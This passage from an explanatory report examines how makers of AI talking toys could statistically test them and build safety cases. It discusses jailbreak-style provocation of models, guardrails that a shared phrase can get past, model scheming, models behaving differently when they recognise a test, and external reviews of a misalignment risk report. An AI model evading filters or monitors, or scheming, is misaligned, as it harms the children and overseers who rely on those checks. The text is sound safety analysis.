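|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9 in 10 million | 3.3 million | 5.2 million |
| 100 | 9 in 100 million | 33 million | 52 million |
| 10 | 9 in a billion | 330 million | 520 million |
| 1 | 9 in 10 billion | 3.3 billion | 5.2 billion |

To support a limit of ten failures a year, a maker therefore needs a failure-free test about 30% as large as a full year of use, so the test must grow with sales. A maker with only a thousand bears on the market could support the same limit with about 330,000 conversations without a failure.

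The test also often fails bears that meet the limit. A bear exactly at the limit would nearly always fail, and a bear's true failure rate would have to be about 28 times lower than the limit for it to have a 90% chance of passing. If the rule allowed one failure, the rate would have to be only about nine times lower. A maker who expects to be close to the limit should therefore ask for a longer test that allows several failures.

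Existing tests are far smaller. A thousand conversations without a failure rule out only failure rates above about three in 1,000, a rate that would mean over three million failures a year across a million bears. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, examined eight standard sets of test questions for language models, the largest with 2,100 questions. A model that passed every question in that set could still have a failure rate of one in 701. Kaur concludes that such tests still have value, since they can certify a model against harms that would occur once in a hundred conversations. But they are several orders of magnitude too small for rare harms.

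### Aircraft software and self-driving cars

Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before toy makers did. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a typical requirement for such software, at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. A program that just met this requirement would fail about once in ten billion hours. On average, testing one copy until the first failure would take over a million years, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years.

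Butler and Finelli made an exception for slow systems. A flight computer may process ten inputs a second, so it has 36,000 chances to fail in an hour. If a system received one input a month, and a tester could try an input in a tenth of a second, testing the same requirement would take about 16 days. They expected this to help little, because slow systems usually need longer to process each input and someone still has to judge whether the outputs are correct. A bear that holds three conversations a day is a slow system in this sense, and most of the difficulty in testing it comes from judging the outputs.

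Littlewood and Strigini asked what an observer who knew nothing else about a program should believe after watching it run without failure. Under their assumptions, a program that has run for *t* hours without failure has an even chance of running for at least another *t* hours before it fails. An observer who wants even odds of a billion failure-free hours must therefore first watch a billion failure-free hours. By the same reasoning, 330 million test conversations without a severe failure would give an even chance that a million bears could go about 110 days without one.

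An observer who already has good reason to trust the program needs less testing. But Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if the requirement is a million hours and the test lasts only a thousand, the observer must be nearly convinced before the test that the program meets the requirement. A maker's reputation can't justify that much confidence. Even if its last four toys all met the standard, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives only a five-in-six chance that the next one will.

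Kalra and Paddock (2016) of the RAND Corporation did this calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*. The death rate for American drivers was 1.09 per 100 million miles, so a self-driving fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to do that. Estimating a death rate this low to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars. Injuries are some 70 times more common than deaths, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that the fleet's injury rate was no higher.

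In response to RAND's work, the blog post *No, you don't need to drive a billion miles* notes that the enormous distances apply to a car only about 10% better than human drivers, while one ten times better can prove it in far fewer miles. In December 2025, a researcher added in the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that every developer takes precautions that give some confidence in a car before it drives at all. Road miles add to this confidence, though the researcher found that strong claims remain hard to prove.

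The robotaxi company Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, with 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance. An independent study covering about 50 million miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). But Waymo collected this evidence while carrying passengers. The moratoria in California and New York rule out collecting evidence this way for toys there, so evidence from use would have to come from other states or countries.

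### Simulated children

One child would need about 6,300 years to have 330 million ten-minute conversations, but the conversations can be simulated. One language model plays the child, the bear's own model replies, and a third model, the *grader*, reads the transcript and flags failures. If each conversation takes a minute of computing and 10,000 run at once, the test takes 23 days.

At one cent per conversation, the test would cost $3.3 million, or $3.30 for each bear sold. At a tenth of a cent, it would cost $330,000. Prices differ widely between models and change often, but the test's cost relative to the maker's running costs doesn't depend on them. If the simulated child and the grader each cost as much to run as the bear's model, a test conversation costs three times as much as a real one. The test then costs about as much as running the model for real children for 11 months. A maker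 that can afford to run the model for a million bears can therefore probably afford to run the test once.

The simulation's results are only reliable if its simulated children behave like real ones, however. A language model asked to play a six-year-old may speak in full sentences and stick to one subject, while a real six-year-old sings, mumbles, and holds the bear up to the dog. A text simulation also leaves out the microphone, so it would miss errors caused by mishearing, which both Miko 3 and Gabbo have made. Testers could play recorded or artificial speech to toy bears with a television on in the background, but these tests would run at the speed of speech, so they would need many thousands of bears.

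A clean test result is no evidence of safety by itself if the test inputs differ from those in real use. Kaur gives a simple proof. Suppose all the harmful conversations belong to one type, which almost never appears in the test but is common in real homes. The test will come out clean however often the product fails in those homes. Test inputs and real inputs often do differ. Kaur compared two standard sets of dangerous requests with 9,089 questions from real chatbot users, and found that the test requests resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real questions.

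Makers can test whether simulated children behave like real ones by comparing how often the bear makes mistakes with each, using mistakes common enough to count. If the bear misunderstands real children in 8% of conversations and simulated ones in 2%, the simulation is leaving something out. Matching rates would remove one reason to doubt the simulation, but they would not prove that the rare failures match too.

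Something similar is already possible for general chatbots. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes how researchers used earlier ChatGPT conversations to forecast how often new models in OpenAI's GPT-5 series would misbehave, then compared the forecasts with the rates after release. For one model, they made the forecasts without knowing the outcome. They analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, with identifying details removed and users who had not allowed such use of their data excluded. Real conversations are a much better source of realistic inputs than a model's imitation of a child, but even 1.3 million without a failure could not rule out about 2,500 failures a year among a million bears.

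To do the same, a toy maker would need a large collection of recorded conversations between children and toys. Misuse of such recordings is one of the harms that led to the moratoria. The school workshop mentioned earlier, with 76 children, is a small substitute.

### Testing where the danger is

A maker who knows the operational profile can do much less testing. Suppose that fire comes up in one conversation in a thousand, and that the bear never explains how to light a match in the other 999. The maker can then test only conversations about fire. To show that the bear will explain this fewer than ten times a year, the maker needs about 330,000 of these conversations without a failure, instead of 330 million conversations of all kinds.

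Both assumptions could be wrong. If fire comes up in one conversation in a hundred, the same clean test only supports a limit of a hundred lessons a year. A conversation can also become dangerous after starting on a harmless subject, as happened with the tester who told Miko about jumping. A sensible maker would mostly test the subjects it worries about but also test a random sample of everything else.

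The conversations also have to be independent. Test writers often produce many variations on a few templates, and a bear that handles one variation well will probably handle the next well. Kaur corrects for this by dividing the number of tests by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of tests in each group and *ρ* measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 for independent to 1 for identical.

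The plush bear has this problem even with perfect simulated children, because it remembers what its owner says. A test that followed 300,000 children for a year each would produce about 330 million conversations, 1,095 from each child. If *ρ* were 0.1, they would be worth roughly three million independent conversations, and the maker could claim only that failures stay below about 1,100 a year, instead of ten. If *ρ* were 0.001, the test would lose only about half its value. The correction is approximate, especially for rare failures, but a maker who reports the number of conversations without the number of simulated children omits a figure that can change the limit a hundredfold.

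After any change to the model, the old test results may no longer apply. Littlewood and Strigini note that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it can make a program. The only way they saw to become confident in a repair was to run the repaired program for a long time without failure. A strict regulator would make the bear's maker repeat the test after every update. Monthly updates would then mean twelve tests a year, costing about eleven times as much as running the model for the children. The maker could update less often, or argue that a small change can't have affected much, but that argument has little basis for an LLM because further training on one subject can change its replies on others.

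### Who grades the transcripts

People can't read 330 million transcripts, so an automated grader has to check most of them. If it catches only 80% of failures, the maker needs 1/0.8 times as many clean conversations, or about 410 million. If it also wrongly flagged one conversation in 10,000, people would have 41,000 transcripts to check, which at a minute each is about 17 weeks' work for one person.

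The 25% increase is modest, but it assumes that the grader is equally likely to miss any kind of failure. The grader may instead catch every lesson on lighting matches and miss every conversation in which the bear asks a child to keep a secret from a parent. In that case, the test could not show how often the bear makes such requests, however many conversations the grader passed.

The maker also has to find out what share of failures the grader catches. Testers would have to plant known failures among the transcripts, because real ones are too rare to measure by reading a random sample of those the grader passed. Even a bear with a failure rate 100 times the limit would fail in only about one in a million conversations. If the grader caught 80 of 100 planted failures, its true catch rate could still be as low as about 72%, and the test would cover only the kinds of failure that somebody had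 thought of.

Someone also has to define what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports results for models asked the same questions many times, using three definitions of failure: harmful replies only; harmful replies and any failure to refuse; and both of these plus gibberish. One model produced gibberish in about 6% of its replies, while another produced almost none but failed to refuse in about 14%. Some of a bear's replies would be harder to classify, such as telling a child that the matches are in the kitchen drawer but that only grown-ups may touch them.

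A percentage alone is not enough to judge a test. A maker's reported failure rate of "0%" after 400 conversations could mean zero failures or one, since one in 400 rounds to zero. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares zero and near-zero results published by AI developers and finds that they count different things. One is based on repeated attempts at a single task, and another on the number of tasks, each with up to 30 attempts.

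Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model. The company tried 328 prompts five times each, and four prompts produced at least one reply more harmful than a standard refusal. This gives a failure rate per prompt of between 0.33% and 3.09%. Users receive individual replies, however, and nobody can calculate the failure rate per reply because the report doesn't give the number of harmful replies among the 1,640.

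### Failures that build up over a conversation

A tester who grades each reply separately can miss a failure that builds up gradually. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) describes conversations in which a filter approves every message even though the conversation as a whole has become unsafe. Its benchmark pairs unsafe conversations with harmless ones of the same length, eight user turns each, so that a detector can't succeed just by flagging long conversations. If a bear remembers earlier conversations, the buildup could take weeks.

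Certifying single replies and multiplying their probabilities of being safe gives a guarantee that weakens exponentially as the conversation grows. If each reply were at least 99.9% safe whatever came before it, a conversation with 60 replies would be at least 0.999⁶⁰, or about 94%, safe. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) offers a stronger guarantee by grouping similar moments in a conversation into "modes" and setting separate bounds for staying in one mode and moving to another. On six LLMs, the observed safety was higher than the bounds, as it should be if they are valid.

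Testers can also sample whole conversations. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) summarizes a method that starts from a map of possible questions and the probability of moving from each question to the next. Testers draw random conversations from the map, count how many end in a catastrophic reply, and calculate an upper limit on the share of all the map's conversations that would end that way. For the bear, one conversation might move from bedtime to the dark, then to candles, and then to matches. The limit is rigorous for conversations on the map but does not apply when a child's conversation goes outside it.

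### Forecasting failures nobody has seen

Researchers have also tried to predict rare failures from much smaller tests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that an LLM may answer the same question safely 999 times and dangerously once. It calls the chance that a particular question produces the bad behavior that question's "elicitation probability". Testers can measure this probability by asking the question repeatedly or reading the model's internal word probabilities, even if no ordinary run of the test would produce a failure.

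They then looked at how the highest elicitation probability in a set of questions rises as the set grows. They converted each question's probability *P* to a score, −ln(−ln *P*). Among the highest-scoring questions, the logarithm of the share of questions above a given score falls roughly linearly as the score rises. They fitted a line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extended it to predict the highest probability in a much larger set.

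The main experiment concerned instructions for making ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. The researchers had a language model write 100,000 questions about each, then used sets of 100 to 1,000 to predict the worst question among 10,000 to 90,000. For forecasts from 900 questions to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, 72% were, and about a third of the forecasts were too low, so they understated the risk. The researchers also forecast the chance of at least one bad output if every question were asked once. With 1,000 test questions, those forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

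With this method, the bear's maker might hold a million test conversations and use them to forecast failures in the billion conversations expected over a year. That is a thousandfold extension, the largest that Jones and colleagues tried in any experiment. They did not test cases in which users' questions differed from the test questions, and extending a straight line can't predict a failure that depends on a phrase unlike anything in the sample. The forecast could also be wrong by a factor of 20, in which case a bear forecast to fail ten times a year might fail 200 times. The method is better suited to rejecting an unsafe bear early, and to showing the maker which conversations came closest to failure, than to proving that a bear meets a strict limit.

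Makers can often repair the failures they find, so they may care more about the kinds they haven't found. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that the next conversation will reveal a new kind of failure. It builds on a method from the 1950s that also applies to counting animal species. If a naturalist has seen many of the species only once, there are probably others still to be found. The basic estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. If 100,000 conversations with the bear revealed twelve kinds of failure, three of them only once, the estimated chance of a new kind in the next conversation would be three in 100,000. Among a million bears, about 33,000 conversations a year would contain a kind of failure that testing hadn't revealed.

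Li and colleagues turn this estimate into an upper limit that stays valid no matter how often the tester checks it. A maker can therefore look at the results every day and stop testing as soon as the limit is low enough, without the penalty for changing the rule halfway. On records of real coding assistants, their limits were tighter than those from simpler versions of the method. They also extended the method to test inputs that differ from real use in a known way, and to cheap automated graders that people check on some of the cases. Someone still has to recognize a new kind of failure when it appears, since the grader that misses secrets would never report them as one.

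### Users who try to provoke a failure

All these rates apply to people who are not trying to make the bear fail. Someone who is trying will choose the questions most likely to work and learn from each reply, so the failure rate in ordinary conversations is a poor guide to that person's chances.

Theory suggests that a determined user can often make a model misbehave. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2023) concludes that if training makes a bad behavior rarer without removing it completely, some prompt can still bring it out. The paper treats the model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part. Each remark that fits the badly behaved part better makes the next reply more likely to come from that part. If the odds of a reply coming from the badly behaved part start at one to a million and each well-chosen remark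 doubles them, twenty remarks make the odds about even.

The proof assumes that the model can be divided in this way, that the parts can be reliably told apart using the right remarks, and that the user can keep going as long as necessary. A maker can weaken the last assumption by ending conversations after ten minutes or, like Miko 3's maker, by making the toy forget. A separate filter can also block a reply the model has already written, though a user may find a way past the filter too.

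*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) addresses the different question of how much any training method can improve a given starting model on a given measure of good behavior. A maker whose bear was close to that limit could still start from a better model or add a filter.

Neither result rules out a low failure rate in ordinary use. Wolf and colleagues show that the twenty remarks exist, but not that a six-year-old will make them. If a child had a one-in-ten chance of making each remark, independently, the sequence would occur once in 10²⁰ conversations, or about once in 90 billion years for a million bears. Real remarks aren't independent, since a child who has mentioned fire is more likely to mention it again, so that figure is unreliable. But testers can measure how often children come across the sequence, even though no amount of testing can show that no such sequence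 exists.

Children do provoke their toys, as the eight with the Curio toys did, and older siblings may be better at it. Testers should include this ordinary mischief in the operational profile and test deliberate attacks separately, counting each whole attempt as one trial. An expert who asks a hundred questions, each based on the last reply, has made one attempt, as Kaur stresses. If thirty experts each tried independently and all failed, the maker could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about one in ten such attempts would succeed.

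Experts' failure to break a system is stronger evidence that it is safe if the experts are good at finding faults. Kaur gives the example of a method that breaks 90% of unsafe systems but only 10% of safe ones. If one attempt fails, the odds that the system is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. It would take about 4,400 clean prompts to distinguish a failure rate of one in 1,000 from one in 2,000 equally well. If the method also broke 90% of safe systems, its failure would be no evidence of safety. A regulator could measure the experts' success rate by first giving them a bear with a known fault.

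For a toy, ordinary use matters more than a skilled attack. An adult who spends an hour getting a teddy bear to talk about knives does little harm alone. But if that adult posts a video of the phrase that worked, thousands of children may try it the next day, and a conversation that testers had correctly estimated at one in a billion would no longer be rare. The maker could block the phrase within hours, but the earlier tests would not have covered the changed bear, so the maker would need to test it again or have other evidence that the change was safe.

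## Safety cases

Besides test results, a maker could offer evidence that it kept dangerous material out of the model's training, built in a timer, and practiced switching off a million bears at once. A *safety case* combines such evidence in a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, aircraft and oil platforms, where testing alone can't show that the worst accidents are rare enough.

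### The maker argues and the regulator judges

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to 1965, in Britain's nuclear industry. Britain required them for offshore oil and gas in 1992, four years after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. Safety cases have since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings.

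Under prescriptive regulation, the regulator chooses the safety measures. It might require every talking toy to have a timer that ends conversations after ten minutes. An inspector could easily check the timer, but the toy can still explain how to light a match before the ten minutes are up. Under goal-setting regulation, the regulator sets a goal, such as a limit on severe failures. Each maker chooses its own measures and argues that they meet the goal, and the regulator accepts or rejects the argument.

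Goal-setting regulation suits new technology because the regulator doesn't have to know in advance which guardrails will work. The regulator must still find the flaws in a safety argument written by people who know the product better. Neither California nor New York has given an agency the job of reviewing such arguments for toys.

### How to build a safety case

The maker first lists every way it can think of that the bear could cause harm. It records each hazard in a *hazard log*, with the name of whoever must deal with it, and then estimates the risk from each one.

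The best response is to remove the hazard. A talking toy bear with no memory, for example, can't draw a child into a conversation that turns unhealthy over several weeks. If the maker can't remove a hazard, it tries to make the harm rarer or milder. A named person, the risk owner, must then decide whether to accept the remaining risk, called the *residual risk*, or spend more on reducing it. In Britain, risk owners make that decision under the ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") standard.

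The argument begins with a top claim about the whole product. This claim should specify the users, the setting and the risk threshold, because a claim like "The bear is safe" is too vague to check. The maker divides the top claim into sub-claims that would together make it true, and keeps dividing them until it can support each one with evidence.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evidence from argument. Evidence establishes a fact, such as that 330,000 test conversations about fire contained no lesson on matches. The argument connects this fact to a claim about real homes by reasoning that the test conversations resembled children's conversations and that the grader would have recognized a lesson. Feakins and colleagues criticize one published AI safety case for going straight from evidence to the claim that a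 system posed no risk of a novel cyberattack, with no argument connecting the two.

Engineers often draw the argument in a safety case as a tree, with the top claim at the root and the evidence at the leaves. They commonly use Goal Structuring Notation, and by 2014 the safety cases for about three-quarters of British military aircraft included it.

Next, the maker and its reviewers look for *defeaters*, which are reasons to doubt a step. A transcript of the bear teaching a child to light a match would contradict a claim directly. If the grader turned out to miss lessons told as bedtime stories, the clean test would no longer support the claim, though the claim might still be true. The maker has to refute each defeater, change the bear, or accept the defeater as remaining doubt. It then states how confident it is in the top claim.

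The maker must also keep the safety case up to date as long as any bear is in use. A new model, a new accident or a new kind of user can undermine a step in the argument that was sound when the bear went on sale.

### A safety case for the bear

For the plush bear, the top claim could be: "A million bears, used at home by children aged 5 to 8 with a parent's phone connected, will produce an average of at most ten severe failures a year." A severe failure means a reply that could lead to serious injury or sexual harm. Emotional dependence would need a separate top claim, supported by a year-long trial.

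| Sub-claim | Evidence | Effect of open-ended conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted topics: when a listed danger comes up, the model gives a severe reply at most once in 1,000 conversations | Graded test conversations on each topic; records of how the model was trained | Weakens it, because children can reach a topic by routes nobody tested |
| Guardrails: a separate filter blocks at least 199 of every 200 severe replies | Results on failures that this model produced, including in long conversations | Weakens it, because the same odd wording may fool both the model and the filter |
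| Session limits: no child can talk to the bear for more than ten minutes at a time or 30 minutes a day | Tests of the timer and a review of its code | None, because the timer works whatever the child says |
| Parental oversight: a parent gets an alert within five minutes of a dangerous conversation | Delivery tests; a trial of how many parents read the alerts | Weakens it, because software must first recognize the danger |
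| Incident response: the maker can switch every bear to scripted lines within an hour of confirming a severe failure | Timed drills; records of past incidents | Small, though someone must first notice the failure |

The estimate of fewer than ten failures a year depends most on the claims about topics and the filter. If a listed danger comes up in one in 1,000 of the bears' 1.1 billion conversations a year, that makes 1.1 million risky conversations. The model would give a severe reply in at most 1,100 of these, and the filter would let through five or six of those replies.

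By the rule of three, 3,000 clean conversations about listed dangers would support the claim about the model, and 600 severe replies, all blocked, would support the claim about the filter. Testing the complete bear for the same combined rate would take 600,000 risky conversations. But a model that fails once in 1,000 conversations would also need about 600,000 conversations to produce the 600 severe replies. The maker will be tempted to write those replies by hand instead, but a filter that blocks handwritten replies may miss the model's own.

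This calculation also leaves out the other 1.09 billion conversations, in which no listed danger comes up. For the total to stay at ten severe failures a year, these conversations can produce only four or five. Showing that by testing alone would take about 700 million clean conversations, more than twice as many as testing the whole bear against the original limit would take. The maker therefore needs another sub-claim, that its list of dangers is nearly complete. Open-endedness weakens this sub-claim most, because a child can always bring up something that isn't on the list.

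A reviewer could also object that the filter and the model may fail together, since both are probably language models and the same bedtime story could fool both. If the filter missed one in ten of the model's real failures instead of one in 200, about 110 a year would reach children. The maker could respond by testing the filter on failures its own model made in hour-long sessions, and by choosing a filter built on a different company's model. If the filter still missed one in ten, the top claim would be false and the maker would have to change the bear.

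The model may also change after the tests. Lee and colleagues point out that products often depend on another company's model, which that company can update without notice. The maker could require a fixed version in its contract and have its server check the version before each conversation and switch to scripted lines if the check fails. This works until the supplier retires that version. The maker would then have to test the replacement.

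A third doubt is whether the simulated children in the tests talk like real ones. Even if the bear makes common mistakes equally often with simulated and real children, its rare failures might be more frequent with real ones, and the safety case should say so. The maker could allow for this doubt by aiming for one failure a year instead of ten.

A video could also teach thousands of children a phrase that gets past the guardrails. The million bears hold about 125,000 conversations an hour. If one in 100 of those children tried the phrase and it worked half the time, there would be over 600 severe failures in an hour, or more than 60 years' allowance. A shutdown that takes an hour would be too slow. The maker could add a monitor that switches the bears to scripted lines as soon as many of them hear the same unusual phrase, but would have to show in drills that the monitor works within a minute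 or so.

Narrowing the bear would strengthen the weakest parts of the argument:

| Change to the bear | What it strengthens | What the child loses |
|---|---|---|
| The model interprets the child's words but chooses a reply from 5,000 lines that people have read | Restricted topics, the filter, and the claim that the list of dangers is complete | New stories and answers to unexpected questions |
| The bear forgets each conversation | Restricted topics, because nothing builds up over weeks | A companion that remembers the child's news |
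| The bear works only within a few meters of a parent's phone | Parental oversight | Play out of a parent's reach |
| The bear talks only about a fixed set of stories | Restricted topics, if the maker can show that it stays within them | Most conversations about the child's own life |

Limiting the toy bear to prewritten lines helps most, but it would then be something like Hello Barbie with better speech recognition, not an open-ended conversational product. Limiting it to a fixed set of stories helps less if the model still composes its replies, because a child may lead it off the subject.

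### Safety cases for AI models

Researchers began adapting safety cases to AI in 2024. *Safety Cases*, by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, described four ways to argue that an AI system won't cause a catastrophe: it is incapable of causing one, outside controls would stop it, it can be trusted not to, or credible AI advisers vouch for it. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI*, by Marie Buhl and colleagues, explained how companies and governments could use the method, and included dangers such as a model helping someone make a weapon. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included safety cases in their safety policies.

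The strongest safety argument for a toy would be that it is incapable of a harm, but a general-purpose model can explain how to light a match. To make that argument for the bear, the maker would have to train a small model on material that leaves out how to light fires, and then check that the model still can't explain it. Most of the bear's safety case is a control argument, because the filter and the timer are controls.

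Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering and law at the University of York, think AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without enough of the method behind it. In their view, AI developers argue that a model is safe because they can't find problems with it at release. An aircraft maker has to show that it made careful decisions throughout design, not just that its planes haven't crashed in tests. The York researchers want AI safety cases to cover everything from the choice of training data to the system's retirement.

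For the bear, this would mean explaining why it needs a memory, why the maker chose that model, and what the maker removed before testing. These decisions could prevent more harm than another million test conversations. But design evidence is weaker for a language model than for a wing. Engineers can calculate how much load a wing will carry from its shape and materials, whereas Lee and colleagues note that developers discover a language model's abilities after training it. Feakins and colleagues' example relies partly on training methods that other researchers have had to evaluate by testing. One such method cut the rate of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals, from over 10% to under 1%. The maker can use design evidence for the timer and the memory, but will still need tests to show what the model says.

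Lee and colleagues offer templates for several AI problems. When no correct answer exists to test against, for example, a developer can argue that its system is no worse than what people use now. Lee and colleagues apply their approach to an AI system that evaluates bids for government contracts. They also propose software that updates a safety case after each test, a second tool that checks it, and a public registry where regulators can compare versions. Kumma's buyers could have used a registry to see which model ran the bear and which tests applied to it.

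Automatic updating creates a new problem. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, worry that AI tools can write a coherent safety case that nobody at the company understands. They propose that whoever approves a system should also make a case for their own understanding of it. The approver would have to show that they can explain, reason with, challenge and revise the safety argument, and predict what would happen if conditions changed. They would also list what they don't understand and say whether it matters.

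A regulator could ask the bear company's safety chief, for example, to predict how many severe replies would get through if the filter failed for a day. The answer is about three, since the figures above imply 1,100 a year without the filter. Someone who had only signed the document might not be able to work that out. Barrett and colleagues tried their method on a fictional robotics company that was considering an AI coding agent, and it led them to improve both the system and the argument. They devised tests of a manager's understanding but haven't yet tried them on any managers. They also note that developers of the most advanced models don't give customers safety cases for those models, so the bear's maker would have to make claims about a component it didn't train and can't fully inspect.

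### An outside review of a real argument

The closest thing to a published safety case for current AI models is Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026). In one section, Anthropic argues that misalignment, a model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend, is unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. The argument has eight main claims, several of them divided into sub-claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. Another, that Anthropic has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong, serves the same purpose as the bear maker's claim that its list of dangers is nearly complete.

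METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this section in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but attributed this more to the models' limited abilities than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

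METR reached similarly mixed verdicts in other reviews. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR accepted the conclusion because of newer evidence, but found that Anthropic's own evidence didn't establish it. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

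Under goal-setting regulation, a regulator who agrees with a toy maker's conclusion but not its argument should send the safety case back and ask for a better one. Suppose the maker argues that a talking bear is safe because of its filter, and the regulator finds the filter poor but thinks the bear is safe because children rarely ask about matches. Children could start asking after one popular video, just as a safety argument based on a model's limited abilities fails once a more capable model replaces it.

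METR's reviewers also depended on what Anthropic showed them. The October review used only the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or cut any part of the review. Anthropic cut nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions. A toy regulator would need the right to see raw transcripts and to publish its verdict without the maker's permission.

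### Objections to the method

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, argued in a 2011 paper that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. People who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and to explain away evidence that it isn't. She preferred to have engineers look for ways the system could be dangerous. Defeaters, which are reasons a claim in the safety case might be wrong, are a partial answer because they make the search for flaws part of the method. But a maker can fill its safety case with weak defeaters it knows how to answer. A better protection is to pay a separate team for every serious flaw it finds, and to let the regulator choose the team.

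The best-known failure of a safety case involved the Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance plane. In September 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refueling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The contractors and officials had finished a safety case for the Nimrod the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in his 2009 Nimrod Review that they had treated the safety case as paperwork and assumed the plane was safe because it had flown for 30 years. He thought a careful safety case would have revealed the fire hazard and prevented the deaths.

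Safety engineers call such documents "paper safety". A toy maker could make the same mistake by arguing that a million children have had the bear for two years without an accident. Haddon-Cave suggested replacing safety cases with "risk cases", to remind their writers to look for danger, but Britain's Ministry of Defence rejected the idea, according to Feakins and colleagues. A short document with a named risk owner is harder to treat as a formality. A regulator can also pick an item from the hazard log and ask to see what the company did about it.

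Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, argued in 2025 that AI companies should publish risk reports instead of safety cases. A risk report estimates how dangerous a system is. Greenblatt thought that writing a safety case would distort a company's thinking, because the company would be trying to reach the conclusion that its system is safe enough. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case also involves collecting evidence about risks throughout development, so the objection applies only to bad safety cases. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' safety claims are still too imprecise for anyone to verify. She wants outside investigators to generate new evidence and publish as much of it as possible.

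Greenblatt's position is stronger for companies that will release their models whatever the risk, because the public then benefits most from an honest estimate. A regulator deciding whether to exempt a toy from a ban needs a yes or no answer, which a risk report doesn't provide unless someone compares the estimate with a threshold. The maker should therefore write a safety case, but the regulator could also require it to publish the evidence, including failed tests, so that researchers who disagree with the argument can draw their own conclusions.

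It is also hard to say how confident anyone should be in the result. Suppose the bear's maker is 95% sure of each of the five sub-claims in the table. If its doubts are independent, it should be only 77% sure that all five are true. If the sub-claims could only be false together, it can be 95% sure, and if no two could be false together, it can be only 75% sure. In 2017 two NASA researchers, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway, showed that proposed formulas for calculating confidence in safety arguments could give implausible results.

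Companies can avoid false precision by using words instead of numbers, but verbal estimates are also hard to combine. Anthropic claims that its models are "very unlikely" to have a severe, pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about. It supports this with four sub-claims, none stronger than "unlikely". Four separate lines of evidence can justify more confidence than any one of them, but only if they wouldn't all fail for the same reason. A model that behaves well because it recognizes a test could undermine several at once, and Anthropic lists this among its report's limitations. A regulator might learn more by asking which single discovery would change the company's mind than by asking for an overall percentage.

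### Whether safety cases reduce accidents

There is little evidence that safety cases prevent accidents. Leveson complained in 2011 that most writing on safety cases explained how to prepare them but gave no data on whether they worked. Even where an industry becomes safer after adopting them, the cause is hard to identify. When Britain introduced them for oil platforms, it had just moved offshore safety to a new regulator, and companies were making other changes after Piper Alpha. The Nimrod crash shows that a bad safety case can fail to prevent an accident, but not how many accidents good ones have prevented.

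Major accidents on oil platforms are so rare that a fair test of whether safety cases prevent them could take decades. Talking toys produce bad replies far more often, so researchers could learn sooner whether safety cases work for them. If a country that allows the toys required safety cases from some makers a year before others, independent testers could compare how much the two groups' failure rates fell. They would have to run the same hidden tests on both groups' toys, because a maker that writes a safety case may also become better at finding and reporting its own failures.

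## How toys are shown to be safe, and what that leaves out

Before a company can sell an ordinary teddy bear in the United States, a laboratory drops it, pulls at its eyes, sets fire to it and checks it for lead. The talking plush bear has to pass the same tests, none of which involves talking to it.

### How an ordinary toy reaches the shops

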